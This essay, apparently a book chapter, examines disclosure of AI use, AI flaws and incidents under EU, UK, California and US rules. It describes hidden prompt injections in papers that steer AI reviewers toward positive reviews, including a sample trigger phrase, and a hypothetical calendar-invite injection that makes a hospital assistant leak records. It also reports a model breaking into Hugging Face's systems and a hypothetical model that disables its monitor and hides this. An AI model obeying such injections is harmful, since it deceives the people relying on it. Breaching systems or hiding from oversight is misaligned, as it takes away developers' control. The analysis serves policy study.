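Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications. It could tell applicants only that an AI helps decide. It could also tell them which factors count, such as time in their job and missed payments. Or it could publish the model, which might start everyone at 40 points, add 4 for each year in the job, subtract 10 for each missed payment and approve anyone who reaches 50.

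An honest applicant learns from the notice that it may be worth asking a person to check the result. A dishonest one gains little from it unless the AI reads something they have written, in which case they can try prompt injection. Honest applicants can use the list of factors to find errors in their records, but dishonest ones can use it to decide what to exaggerate. If the model is published, an applicant on 48 points can see that claiming one more year in the job would be enough. If the score is too complicated to work out by hand, they can run a thousand versions of the form through the model at home and submit the one that scores best. Researchers could use the published model to look for discrimination, but most applicants would learn more from a plain explanation.

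### Hidden instructions in research papers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had hidden instructions in their papers to influence reviewers who left the reviewing to a chatbot. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters, which a person would miss but a language model would read. Nikkei found 17 such papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025).

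Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication, for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW" and found 18 papers. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance and two asked for both. The other three dictated the review, telling the model to praise the paper's novelty and technical depth and to criticise only small, easily fixed flaws. Nature also found 18 papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

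The true number is probably higher. Lin points out that authors could include the instructions in the copy they send to reviewers and remove them before posting the paper publicly. A search for known phrases also misses anyone who used different words. But Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites, so the practice may have been largely confined to computer science.

One author defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this because a real trap would not benefit the author. It could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper. But Lin does not assume that every author deliberately cheated. Many papers used nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another, some perhaps without much thought.

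### Whether the hidden text changes a review

Lin cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which inserted text raised an AI reviewer's scores from 5.34 to 7.99, and the reviews agreed with the inserted text up to 90% of the time. Lin also cites a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions, which stayed above 94% after a person paraphrased the result. These last two figures are probably less relevant, because paraphrasing matters mainly when the instruction is meant to add a telltale phrase that exposes the use of AI. A model that will add a harmless phrase to a review may not change its verdict as readily.

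The effect of hidden text also depends on what the reviewer asks for. When Lin explicitly asked a model for negative or critical comments, the hidden text had no effect. *Publish to Perish* (Collu and colleagues, 2025) tested several types of hidden instruction on a range of commercial models, using 26 papers and different reviewer requests. It confirmed that the models were vulnerable, but some attacks had little effect.

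Hidden text can therefore change what a chatbot writes, but that may not get the paper accepted. The reviewer may edit the chatbot's text or ignore it, other reviewers may disagree, and an editor or committee makes the final decision. The experiments did not measure how often an attack leads to acceptance after these steps.

### Whether authors needed an announcement

The 18 papers did not depend on anyone disclosing that reviewers used AI. One of them was online in December 2024, before any major AI conference had openly given every submission an AI review. Many publishers banned reviewers from using AI. Lin cites figures showing that, of the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. But researchers knew that some colleagues ignored such bans. Lin also cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences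 in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT came out.

A guess was enough because the author only has to add a line of white text. If one reviewer in ten gives the paper to a chatbot, a paper with three reviewers has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9^3) of reaching at least one chatbot. If all three reviewers read the paper themselves, the author loses nothing unless somebody notices the text.

More detailed information could have made the attack stronger. Lin reports that hidden instructions work better inside the markers a model uses to separate its user's words from other text. An author who knew which model would read the paper could use that model's markers. None of the 18 papers did this, as we would expect if their authors were guessing. For this attack, naming the model would probably help authors more than announcing that reviewers use AI.

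The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared in July 2025 that hiding a request for a favourable review in a paper was misconduct, even though it had forbidden reviewers to write reviews with AI. It compared this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. In March 2026 ICML used hidden text itself to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but did. It hid instructions in the submitted papers that told a language model to include particular phrases in its review, then rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers whose reviews contained them. Authors who guess that some reviewers will use AI despite a ban are evidently right.

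The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) openly used AI to review papers for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. Every paper received an AI review as well as human ones. The AI summarised the paper, checked the literature and criticised the technical work, but gave no score. Senior committee members saw its review first, and authors and human reviewers saw it later.

An announcement like this raises an author's chance of reaching an AI from perhaps 27% to 100%, but the author has less to gain, because the AI gives no score and people still make the decision. The organisers can also prepare the paper before the AI reads it, for instance by using software to compare the text stored in the file with the text visible in a picture of each page. White text appears only in the stored version. A reviewer who secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot is unlikely to run this check.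 Lin's search came before the AAAI-26 reviews, so it cannot show whether the announcement encouraged more authors to try.

The evidence from job applications is weaker. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls hidden prompts in papers an obvious extension of a trick job applicants were already using, which was to hide instructions in their CVs to fool screening software. Lin gives the same history. Neither reports how many applicants do this or whether it has ever got anyone an interview. Still, the trick suggests that applicants, like authors, can act on a guess that software will screen them, so an employer gets little protection from not disclosing it.

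### Why secrecy counted against SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (risk indication system), to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies combined their records about people in a chosen area, and SyRI compared the records with a risk model and reported the people who seemed worth investigating. It read official records rather than essays or letters, so nobody could have fooled it with hidden text. The government worried instead about disclosing the factors in the model.

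In 2017 the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs decided to keep the risk models of its fraud detection system, SyRI, secret, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. In 2018 the political party D66 drafted a motion asking the government to publish SyRI's algorithms or, if that was impossible, to have them audited. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary responsible, advised against the motion and warned that offenders could adapt their behaviour if they knew the models. The motion never came to a vote. AlgorithmWatch objects that many of the factors were already known or easy to guess.

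Civil rights groups sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour. It held in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020) that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate reason for a state to interfere with privacy. But the interference has to be proportionate, so the court needed to know what SyRI did with people's data.

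The two sides disagreed about how sophisticated the system was, and the state refused to give the court the risk model or other information it needed to check the state's description. The state again argued that citizens could adjust their behaviour if it disclosed the model. Because the state withheld the model from the judges as well as from possible fraudsters, the judges could not confirm that the intrusion was justified.

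Secrecy also made it hard for people to defend themselves. The state had to announce each SyRI project in the official gazette, but it did not have to tell individuals that it had processed their data or reported them as a risk. They could find out about a report only by asking. Human Rights Watch (2020) notes that people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them without knowing how the calculation worked.

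The court was also concerned about discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, which created a risk that the system would treat people as suspects because they were poor or had a migrant background. The state said it had safeguards against this, but outsiders could not test them without access to the model.

The court found that the legislation as a whole struck the wrong balance, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. It did not rule that governments must publish every fraud model. D66's second option, a technical audit, would have addressed some of the court's concern without showing the model to fraudsters. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, reports that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

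### Deceiving a system and improving what it measures

The Dutch government's argument had some merit. AlgorithmWatch discusses low water use as a possible warning sign that someone who claims benefits at an address lives elsewhere. A fraudster who knows this can leave a tap running. The meter reading will still be accurate, but it will no longer help show where the person lives.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 households are making false claims. A rule that flags low water use picks out 70% of them (140 households) and 3% of the honest ones (294 households), so about 32% of the flagged households are fraudulent. The government then publishes the rule, and half of the 140 start running their taps to avoid being flagged. The rule now flags 70 fraudulent households and the same 294 honest ones, so only about 19% of the flagged households are fraudulent. Publishing the rule has helped some fraudsters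 avoid detection and made a flag less reliable as evidence of fraud.

But the 294 honest households need to know about the rule too. As AlgorithmWatch points out, they may collect rainwater, live frugally or have a broken meter. If an investigator tells them why the system flagged them, they can explain. Telling each household after the system flags it gives honest people most of the benefit and fraudsters much less, because nobody can change last year's water use. Fraudsters may still learn from the explanation and tell others, so the rule will gradually become less useful.

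Organisations can publish a factor in advance with little risk when changing the real situation is easier than faking the evidence. If a bank says that missed payments count against applicants, and it gets its information from other lenders, the easiest way to improve one's record is to pay on time, which is also what the bank wants. If the bank says that time in the job counts but never checks it, the easiest response is to lie. Organisations can often make faking harder by checking the information with someone else.

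A factor can be hard to fake and still predict repayment poorly. Somebody might stay in a job they dislike only to reach the bank's threshold. Their extra time in the job would be real, but it may not make them any more likely to repay a loan. If it doesn't, publishing the factor also helps critics point out that the bank is rewarding the wrong thing.

People can't learn what to improve from a bare notice that an AI is involved. Such a notice encourages deception mainly when the AI reads free text, and the organisation can screen that text for hidden instructions. Disclosing a list of factors can encourage either deception or improvement, depending on which takes less effort. Disclosing the exact model makes deception easiest, since people can do just enough to pass a threshold. Most individuals need this disclosure least, although an auditor may need it to check for discrimination.

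### Notices and explanations in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses several of these forms of disclosure. It classes many AI systems used in employment, education, public benefits, policing and migration as high-risk. Under Article 26, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, organisations must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. According to one of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decision it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

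Article 26 does not require organisations to list the factors or publish the model. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after a decision that has a legal or similarly serious effect on them, if they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This is tiered disclosure to one person, made after the organisation has collected its data. It therefore suits a case like the household with low water use, though if many people compared their explanations, they could work out the rules.

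Most of these duties are not yet fully in effect. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which took effect shortly before the original deadline of 2 August. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Duty under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 |
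| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | In force since 2 August 2026, with exceptions for fighting crime |
| Tell people that a high-risk AI helps to decide about them | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Explain an individual decision | Not postponed, but its reach is uncertain until December 2027 |
| Register high-risk systems | Not postponed, but its reach is uncertain until December 2027 |

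*Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, confirms that the first two duties now apply. A benefits office therefore has to disclose that its chatbot is an AI, but Article 26 does not yet require it to disclose that an AI ranks the claims.

The uncertainty about explanations and registration comes from how the EU changed the dates. It postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, including the notice duty and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. It did not change the dates for the articles on explanation and registration. Those articles formally apply, but they refer to a category of systems whose definition does not take effect for another year. In *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, the Business & Human Rights Resource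 Centre repeats a report that registration appeared to have slipped to the second half of 2027, although the unchanged article could mean that companies already have to register.

People judged by high-risk systems already in use when the rules start may wait much longer for a notice, because the Act generally applies to those systems only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Existing EU data protection law fills part of the gap by giving people rights to information about important decisions made entirely by automated means, but a system that only advises an official can fall outside those rules.

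### Public registers and their exemptions

The AI Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, and the public will be able to search most of it. A person who suspects that an agency uses AI could check without waiting for a notice, and journalists could compare agencies. But under Article 49, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see.

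People in these areas may lose both ways of finding out. For police systems, the Act replaces the ordinary notice with the rules in an older directive on police data, which lets countries delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. Secrecy about a particular investigation is easy to defend, since a suspect who learned of it could destroy evidence. It is harder to see how asylum seekers could exploit knowing only that an authority uses AI to assess applications, unless the AI reads their written statements. They would have a strong interest in knowing, because a mistake could send them back to a dangerous country.

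The authorities with access to the non-public section also get less information. A normal entry briefly describes the data a system uses and how it works, but Article 49 leaves out this description for police and migration systems. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the required fields and marks those that do not apply to these systems. Tiered disclosure ordinarily gives people with restricted access more detail than the public. The authorities can demand documents in other ways, but the register alone would not have given the judges in the SyRI case the information they lacked.

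The United Kingdom has had a similar register since 2022, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Government bodies use it to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to take part, and began phasing in the requirement that March. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, departments must now publish a record for each tool or show how they plan to. The requirement is government policy, not legislation, and a plan to publish tells the public little.

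Departments do not always have much to fear from publishing ATRS records. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a tool that automatically takes money off the energy bills of people who qualify. Another tool, used by Camden Council in London, finds tenants who are falling behind on their rent so that staff can offer help. Few tenants would want to avoid this help, although some people might pretend to qualify for the energy discount.

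The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets departments withhold information if publishing it would endanger health and safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or allow "gaming" of a process. The gaming exemption makes sense for an exact threshold or a factor that people can easily fake, but less so for the existence or purpose of a tool, since knowing these would rarely help anyone cheat. If departments could use the exemption to withhold a whole record without showing how people would game the tool, they would be repeating the argument that failed in The Hague.

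## Reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities

When an AI system fails, or somebody discovers how to make it fail, the people who could prevent the next failure need more detail than a notice gives. An attacker would need more detail too. Incident reports describe something that happened, while vulnerability reports describe something that could. In August 2026, OpenAI published an incident report about its own models hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the previous month. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the hack was inadvertent and OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner. Khan's private message to Cline in January was a vulnerability report about a flaw that soon led to an incident.

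Publishing a vulnerability may give criminals a method that none of them had. After an attack, at least one attacker already knows the method, so an incident report can spread it to others but not introduce it. But the report also names a victim, who may still be repairing the damage. People who find flaws usually want credit for them, while companies that have been attacked often prefer to keep it quiet.

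### One flaw and three timetables

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI scheduling assistant used in hospitals sends out patient records if a calendar invitation contains certain hidden text. The maker needs 60 days to fix the flaw, and most hospitals take another 30 days to install the fix.

| Day | Full disclosure | Coordinated disclosure | Tiered disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher publishes everything, including the hidden text | The researcher tells only the maker | The researcher tells only the maker |
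| 7 | Hospitals and attackers have the same details | Hospitals know nothing | Hospitals learn that they should disconnect calendars. A regulator gets the full record |
| 60 | The maker releases a fix | The maker releases a fix | The maker releases a fix and a public summary |
| 90 | Most hospitals have the fix | The researcher publishes the details | The hidden text stays with the maker and the regulator |

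Under full disclosure, attackers know the method for 90 days before most hospitals install the fix, although a hospital whose staff see the news can disconnect its calendars on the first day. Under coordinated disclosure, hospitals cannot protect themselves for 60 days, which is harmless only if nobody else finds the flaw. Tiered disclosure shortens that period to a week, but hundreds of hospitals then have to keep the warning from attackers.

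Finders usually set a deadline for publishing a flaw so that the maker cannot delay a fix forever. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, allows 90 days, and normally waits another 30 if the maker fixes the flaw in time. In July 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, but not the technical details. Companies that build on the product then know that a fix is coming, but attackers also learn which product to examine.

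### Attacks and fixes after publication

Publication makes companies release patches faster, although the timetable above assumes that the maker takes 60 days whatever the researcher does. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues measured this effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws, and from SecurityFocus, a website that published them. Disclosure multiplied the chance that a company would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If a company's chance of releasing a patch each day rose from 1% to 2.5%, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. Makers of open-source software were faster than others, and severe flaws were patched sooner.

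Publication also helps attackers. In an earlier study, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar used attack data to compare secret flaws, published but unpatched flaws, and patched flaws. On average, patched flaws attracted the most attacks. When a company patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks rose sharply and then declined. A likely reason is that attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the company changed. A patch therefore also discloses the flaw, which helps attackers target anyone who has not installed it.

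In 2011, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra published their first paper on who gets attacked and when, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare flaws that finders had published in full with flaws that had gone through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks faster and more widespread, but did not change their total number. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers choose times when security staff are busy.

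These results do not show that full disclosure is always worse, because the harm depends on whether attackers already know the flaw. Suppose publication moves the fix from day 100 to day 40. If no attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before day 120, but publication leads to attacks from day 5, it creates 35 days of danger. If attackers have been using the flaw since day 0, publication cuts the danger from 100 days to 40. The studies were also observational, and people who publish everything at once may choose different flaws, or deal with less cooperative companies, than people who wait.

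All this evidence predates AI-assisted attacks. More recent figures suggest that attackers now have less need to wait for publication. The security company VulnCheck reported in January 2026 that it had identified 884 flaws whose exploitation first came to light in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. These percentages cover only exploited flaws, a small minority of all published flaws. Publication cannot have caused the attacks that came before it, and a longer delay would have left defenders uninformed while those attacks continued.

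AI makes published flaws easier to exploit. In 2025 Saad Ullah and colleagues built CVE-Genie, a group of AI agents that starts from a CVE entry, rebuilds the faulty software and writes a working attack. It succeeded with 428 of 841 recent CVEs, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Leaving attack scripts out of an advisory, as Palmer did for Lovable, therefore protects people less than it used to. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also noted that AI is giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. But a hospital still has to test and install each fix, and the time that takes may not shrink as quickly.

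### What California's SB 53 requires

A law can set the timetable instead of leaving it to the finder and the maker. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had just vetoed a bill on AI safety, asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern the most capable models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their models, and outside evaluators would have legal protection to test them. A reporting system would collect cases of harm after release, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure. Existing regulators could act on many of these cases, and the system would also reveal gaps in the regulators' powers.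 The report did not endorse any bill.

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and respond to safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. When developers release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their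 assessments of these risks and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A reader can therefore usually tell whether information was redacted or simply left out, much as CISA wants for SBOMs. An attacker learns little from the description, since a statement such as "We removed the details of how we store model weights" reveals only that the developer has such details and considers them sensitive.

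AI developers report incidents to the state of California in confidence. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, a short, plain-language description, why the event qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Members of the public can report incidents to the office, but they cannot use California's public records law to obtain the developers' reports.

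The public will see much less. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents, without anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Suppose a model disables a monitoring program and hides this from its developer. The state would learn what happened within about two weeks. A year later, the public might read that one developer had reported one case of deception. That sentence would be of almost no use to an attacker, but also of almost no use to another company that relies on a similar monitoring program. The state may pass reports to other government bodies, but the law doesn't create a channel for warning other developers.

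The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. A developer would not have to report a hack like the one on Hugging Face just because a model broke into another company's systems. SB 53 does not require developers to report an ordinary vulnerability, even a serious one, before it causes harm. The state will therefore learn about relatively few failures, usually after they have caused harm.

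### Incident rules in Europe and on American stock markets

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. One duty requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act suggests deadlines from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 covers such theft only if somebody dies or is hurt.

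The second duty requires providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities. Like the right to an explanation, it depends on a definition of "high-risk" that does not take effect until December 2027.

The United States has no equivalent national rule for AI, but companies listed on its stock markets have to disclose cyberattacks to investors. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, a company must file a public report within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on its business. It may leave out technical details of its systems, planned response or possible vulnerabilities if publishing them would impede the response. The US attorney general can also delay a filing that would seriously threaten national security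 or public safety.

| Rule | Deadline | Who gets the details | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A state office | Anonymous yearly figures |
| AI Act, most capable models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Nothing automatically |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | At most 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National authorities | Nothing automatically |
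| SEC rule | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | Nobody, under this rule | A named company's account without sensitive technical details |

The SEC rule is the only one of these that reliably makes public which company had an incident. Its exemption protects against attackers tailoring their methods, since companies need not disclose how the intruders got in. It does less to stop attackers from selecting targets, because they still learn that a named company is in the middle of repairs. Criminals can also use the rule to threaten victims. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack, although the rule had not yet taken effect. American banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to abolish the requirement, partly because of such pressure. Reporting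 anonymously to a regulator would avoid this pressure but leave investors and customers uninformed.

### Whether outsiders can report a flaw

These laws mostly require companies to report on themselves. Outsiders also find many flaws, but they can use coordinated disclosure only if the company accepts their reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined whether 264 AI vendors had a published way to report flaws and what their policies covered. They chose the vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner, to avoid including companies merely because they advertised "AI". They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the standard files that list a website's security contact. They then compared current and past versions of the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and 260 academic articles.

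Piao and colleagues found that 96 vendors (36%) had no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. They divided the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors, typically model providers, explained which AI flaws they wanted to hear about. The 115 "silent" ones accepted reports but did not mention AI. The 103 "restrictive" ones rejected reports about AI or had no reporting channel.

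The policies treated flaws that resemble ordinary security problems differently from flaws in what a model says.

| Type of flaw | How often it was in scope |
|---|---|
| Extracting a copy of the model | 90% |
| Inputs altered to fool the model | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 17% |

Few vendors discuss AI flaws, so these percentages are based on small numbers, but it is clear that someone who finds a new jailbreak will often have no one to report it to and must either keep it secret or publish it. Vendors have some excuse, because a jailbreak is much harder to patch than a coding mistake. Yet most of the incidents in the comparison involved unsafe content, while vendors and academics concentrated on technical flaws.

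A vendor's reporting policy reveals a little to attackers. If the policy excludes jailbreaks, for example, an attacker can infer that fewer people are being paid to find them. Having no policy would do much more harm, because it would leave honest finders without a reporting channel, which attackers don't need.

The study counted policies but did not test whether anyone answered reports. Cline had a security address and still left Khan waiting for weeks. Someone who finds a flaw may also fear a lawsuit, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith research as well as audits. They propose that auditors conduct a new review after a serious incident, in which they could check the company's account against its internal records.

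### Encryption weaknesses announced without details

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not say which cryptography was affected. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

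Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication put nobody in immediate danger. The newer findings affect systems that people already rely on, and the companies took them to the US government first.

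The government then told the public in stages. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of its most sensitive systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to withstand a future quantum computer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Some companies received more information in private. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

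Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, argued for this kind of caution the day before the two companies' announcement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because people need time to assess it and protect themselves. But she distinguishes delaying publication from slowing research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If the American companies stopped looking, an adversary could still find the same weakness, and defenders would have no warning.

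Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography. Still, two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports her argument because it suggests that other teams with strong models could do so too. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article in their defence, though they also have an interest in continuing their research.

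Her argument leaves open who should decide what to withhold, and for how long. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the people who know the details can't share them. He understands that they are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards for cryptography, published one short statement that named no algorithms. Everyone else had to rely on "breadcrumbs". In late November, amid rumours about AI breakthroughs, 21 researchers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose a break and tell those affected. If the companies or an intelligence agency showed it the findings, a group like this could judge for itself whether secrecy is still necessary.

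### What an attacker learns from the announcement

An attacker first learns from such a report that a weakness exists and that AI can find it. Knowing this can make an uncertain search worth funding. Suppose a hostile government estimates that a search for such a weakness would cost $10 million, would produce something worth $200 million, and has a 2% chance of success. The expected return is $4 million, which is less than the cost. If the government hears that two companies have succeeded and raises its estimate to 30%, the expected return becomes $60 million.

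An attacker next needs to know where to look. The NSA did not name the affected systems, but within hours of its advisory the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had a likely answer. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency told operators to check for a list of methods that included most elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography lets computers agree on keys and sign messages, and its security depends on how hard it is to work out a secret number from a public point on a curve. The agency still accepted a large curve called P-384 and did not list RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agency reported no breakthrough in quantum computing.

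The pattern also gives some indication of how strong the attack might be. The best published general attack on an *n*-bit curve takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps, which is 2^128 for a 256-bit curve and 2^192 for P-384. If a hypothetical new attack took only 2^(*n*/3) steps, these figures would fall to about 2^85 and 2^128. A rich organisation might then be able to attack the 256-bit curve, while P-384 would be as strong as the 256-bit curve was before. Any attack with a similar effect would explain why the agency accepts one curve and not the other. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post by a security researcher at Columbia University, also infers that an AI has found an attack that is just about good enough to threaten some curves, and has probably made no progress on RSA.

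The appearance of the 256-bit curves on the NSA's list proves little, because the list was of methods the NSA had not approved under its existing rules, which already excluded those curves. Prince told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which would leave an attacker with two possibilities to investigate. But the rumours became more specific in the days before the companies' announcement, as Cook (2026) describes in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*. The announcement then ruled out some possibilities by saying that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards.

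None of this gives an attacker a working method. A criminal who steals passwords gains almost nothing from knowing that 256-bit curves may be weak. The hints are more useful to a government or company with excellent mathematicians and a strong AI model. This resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", although such teams may well have been searching already. The withheld dates would have helped them too, because they could have compared them with the companies' model releases to estimate how capable a model the search requires.

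Defenders could act on the announcement without knowing the method, because a replacement already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Privately warning everyone who uses the affected methods would have been as impractical as in Swire's Outlook example. But without more detail, a company that cannot replace everything at once doesn't know whether to start with its elliptic curves or its RSA keys, and Prince's advice and the NSA's imply different answers. If Valsorda's inference is right, officials could help such companies by confirming it. This would reveal little to capable attackers, because they have read the same advisory.

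Delaying publication of the method would not remove all the danger. Once a hospital has patched its scheduling assistant, the details of the old flaw can no longer hurt it. But an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them after learning how. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, and replacing the cryptography protects only messages sent afterwards. How long the method should stay secret therefore depends on how long the old messages matter. SMBlog notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while hardly anyone needs to protect their shopping history for that long.
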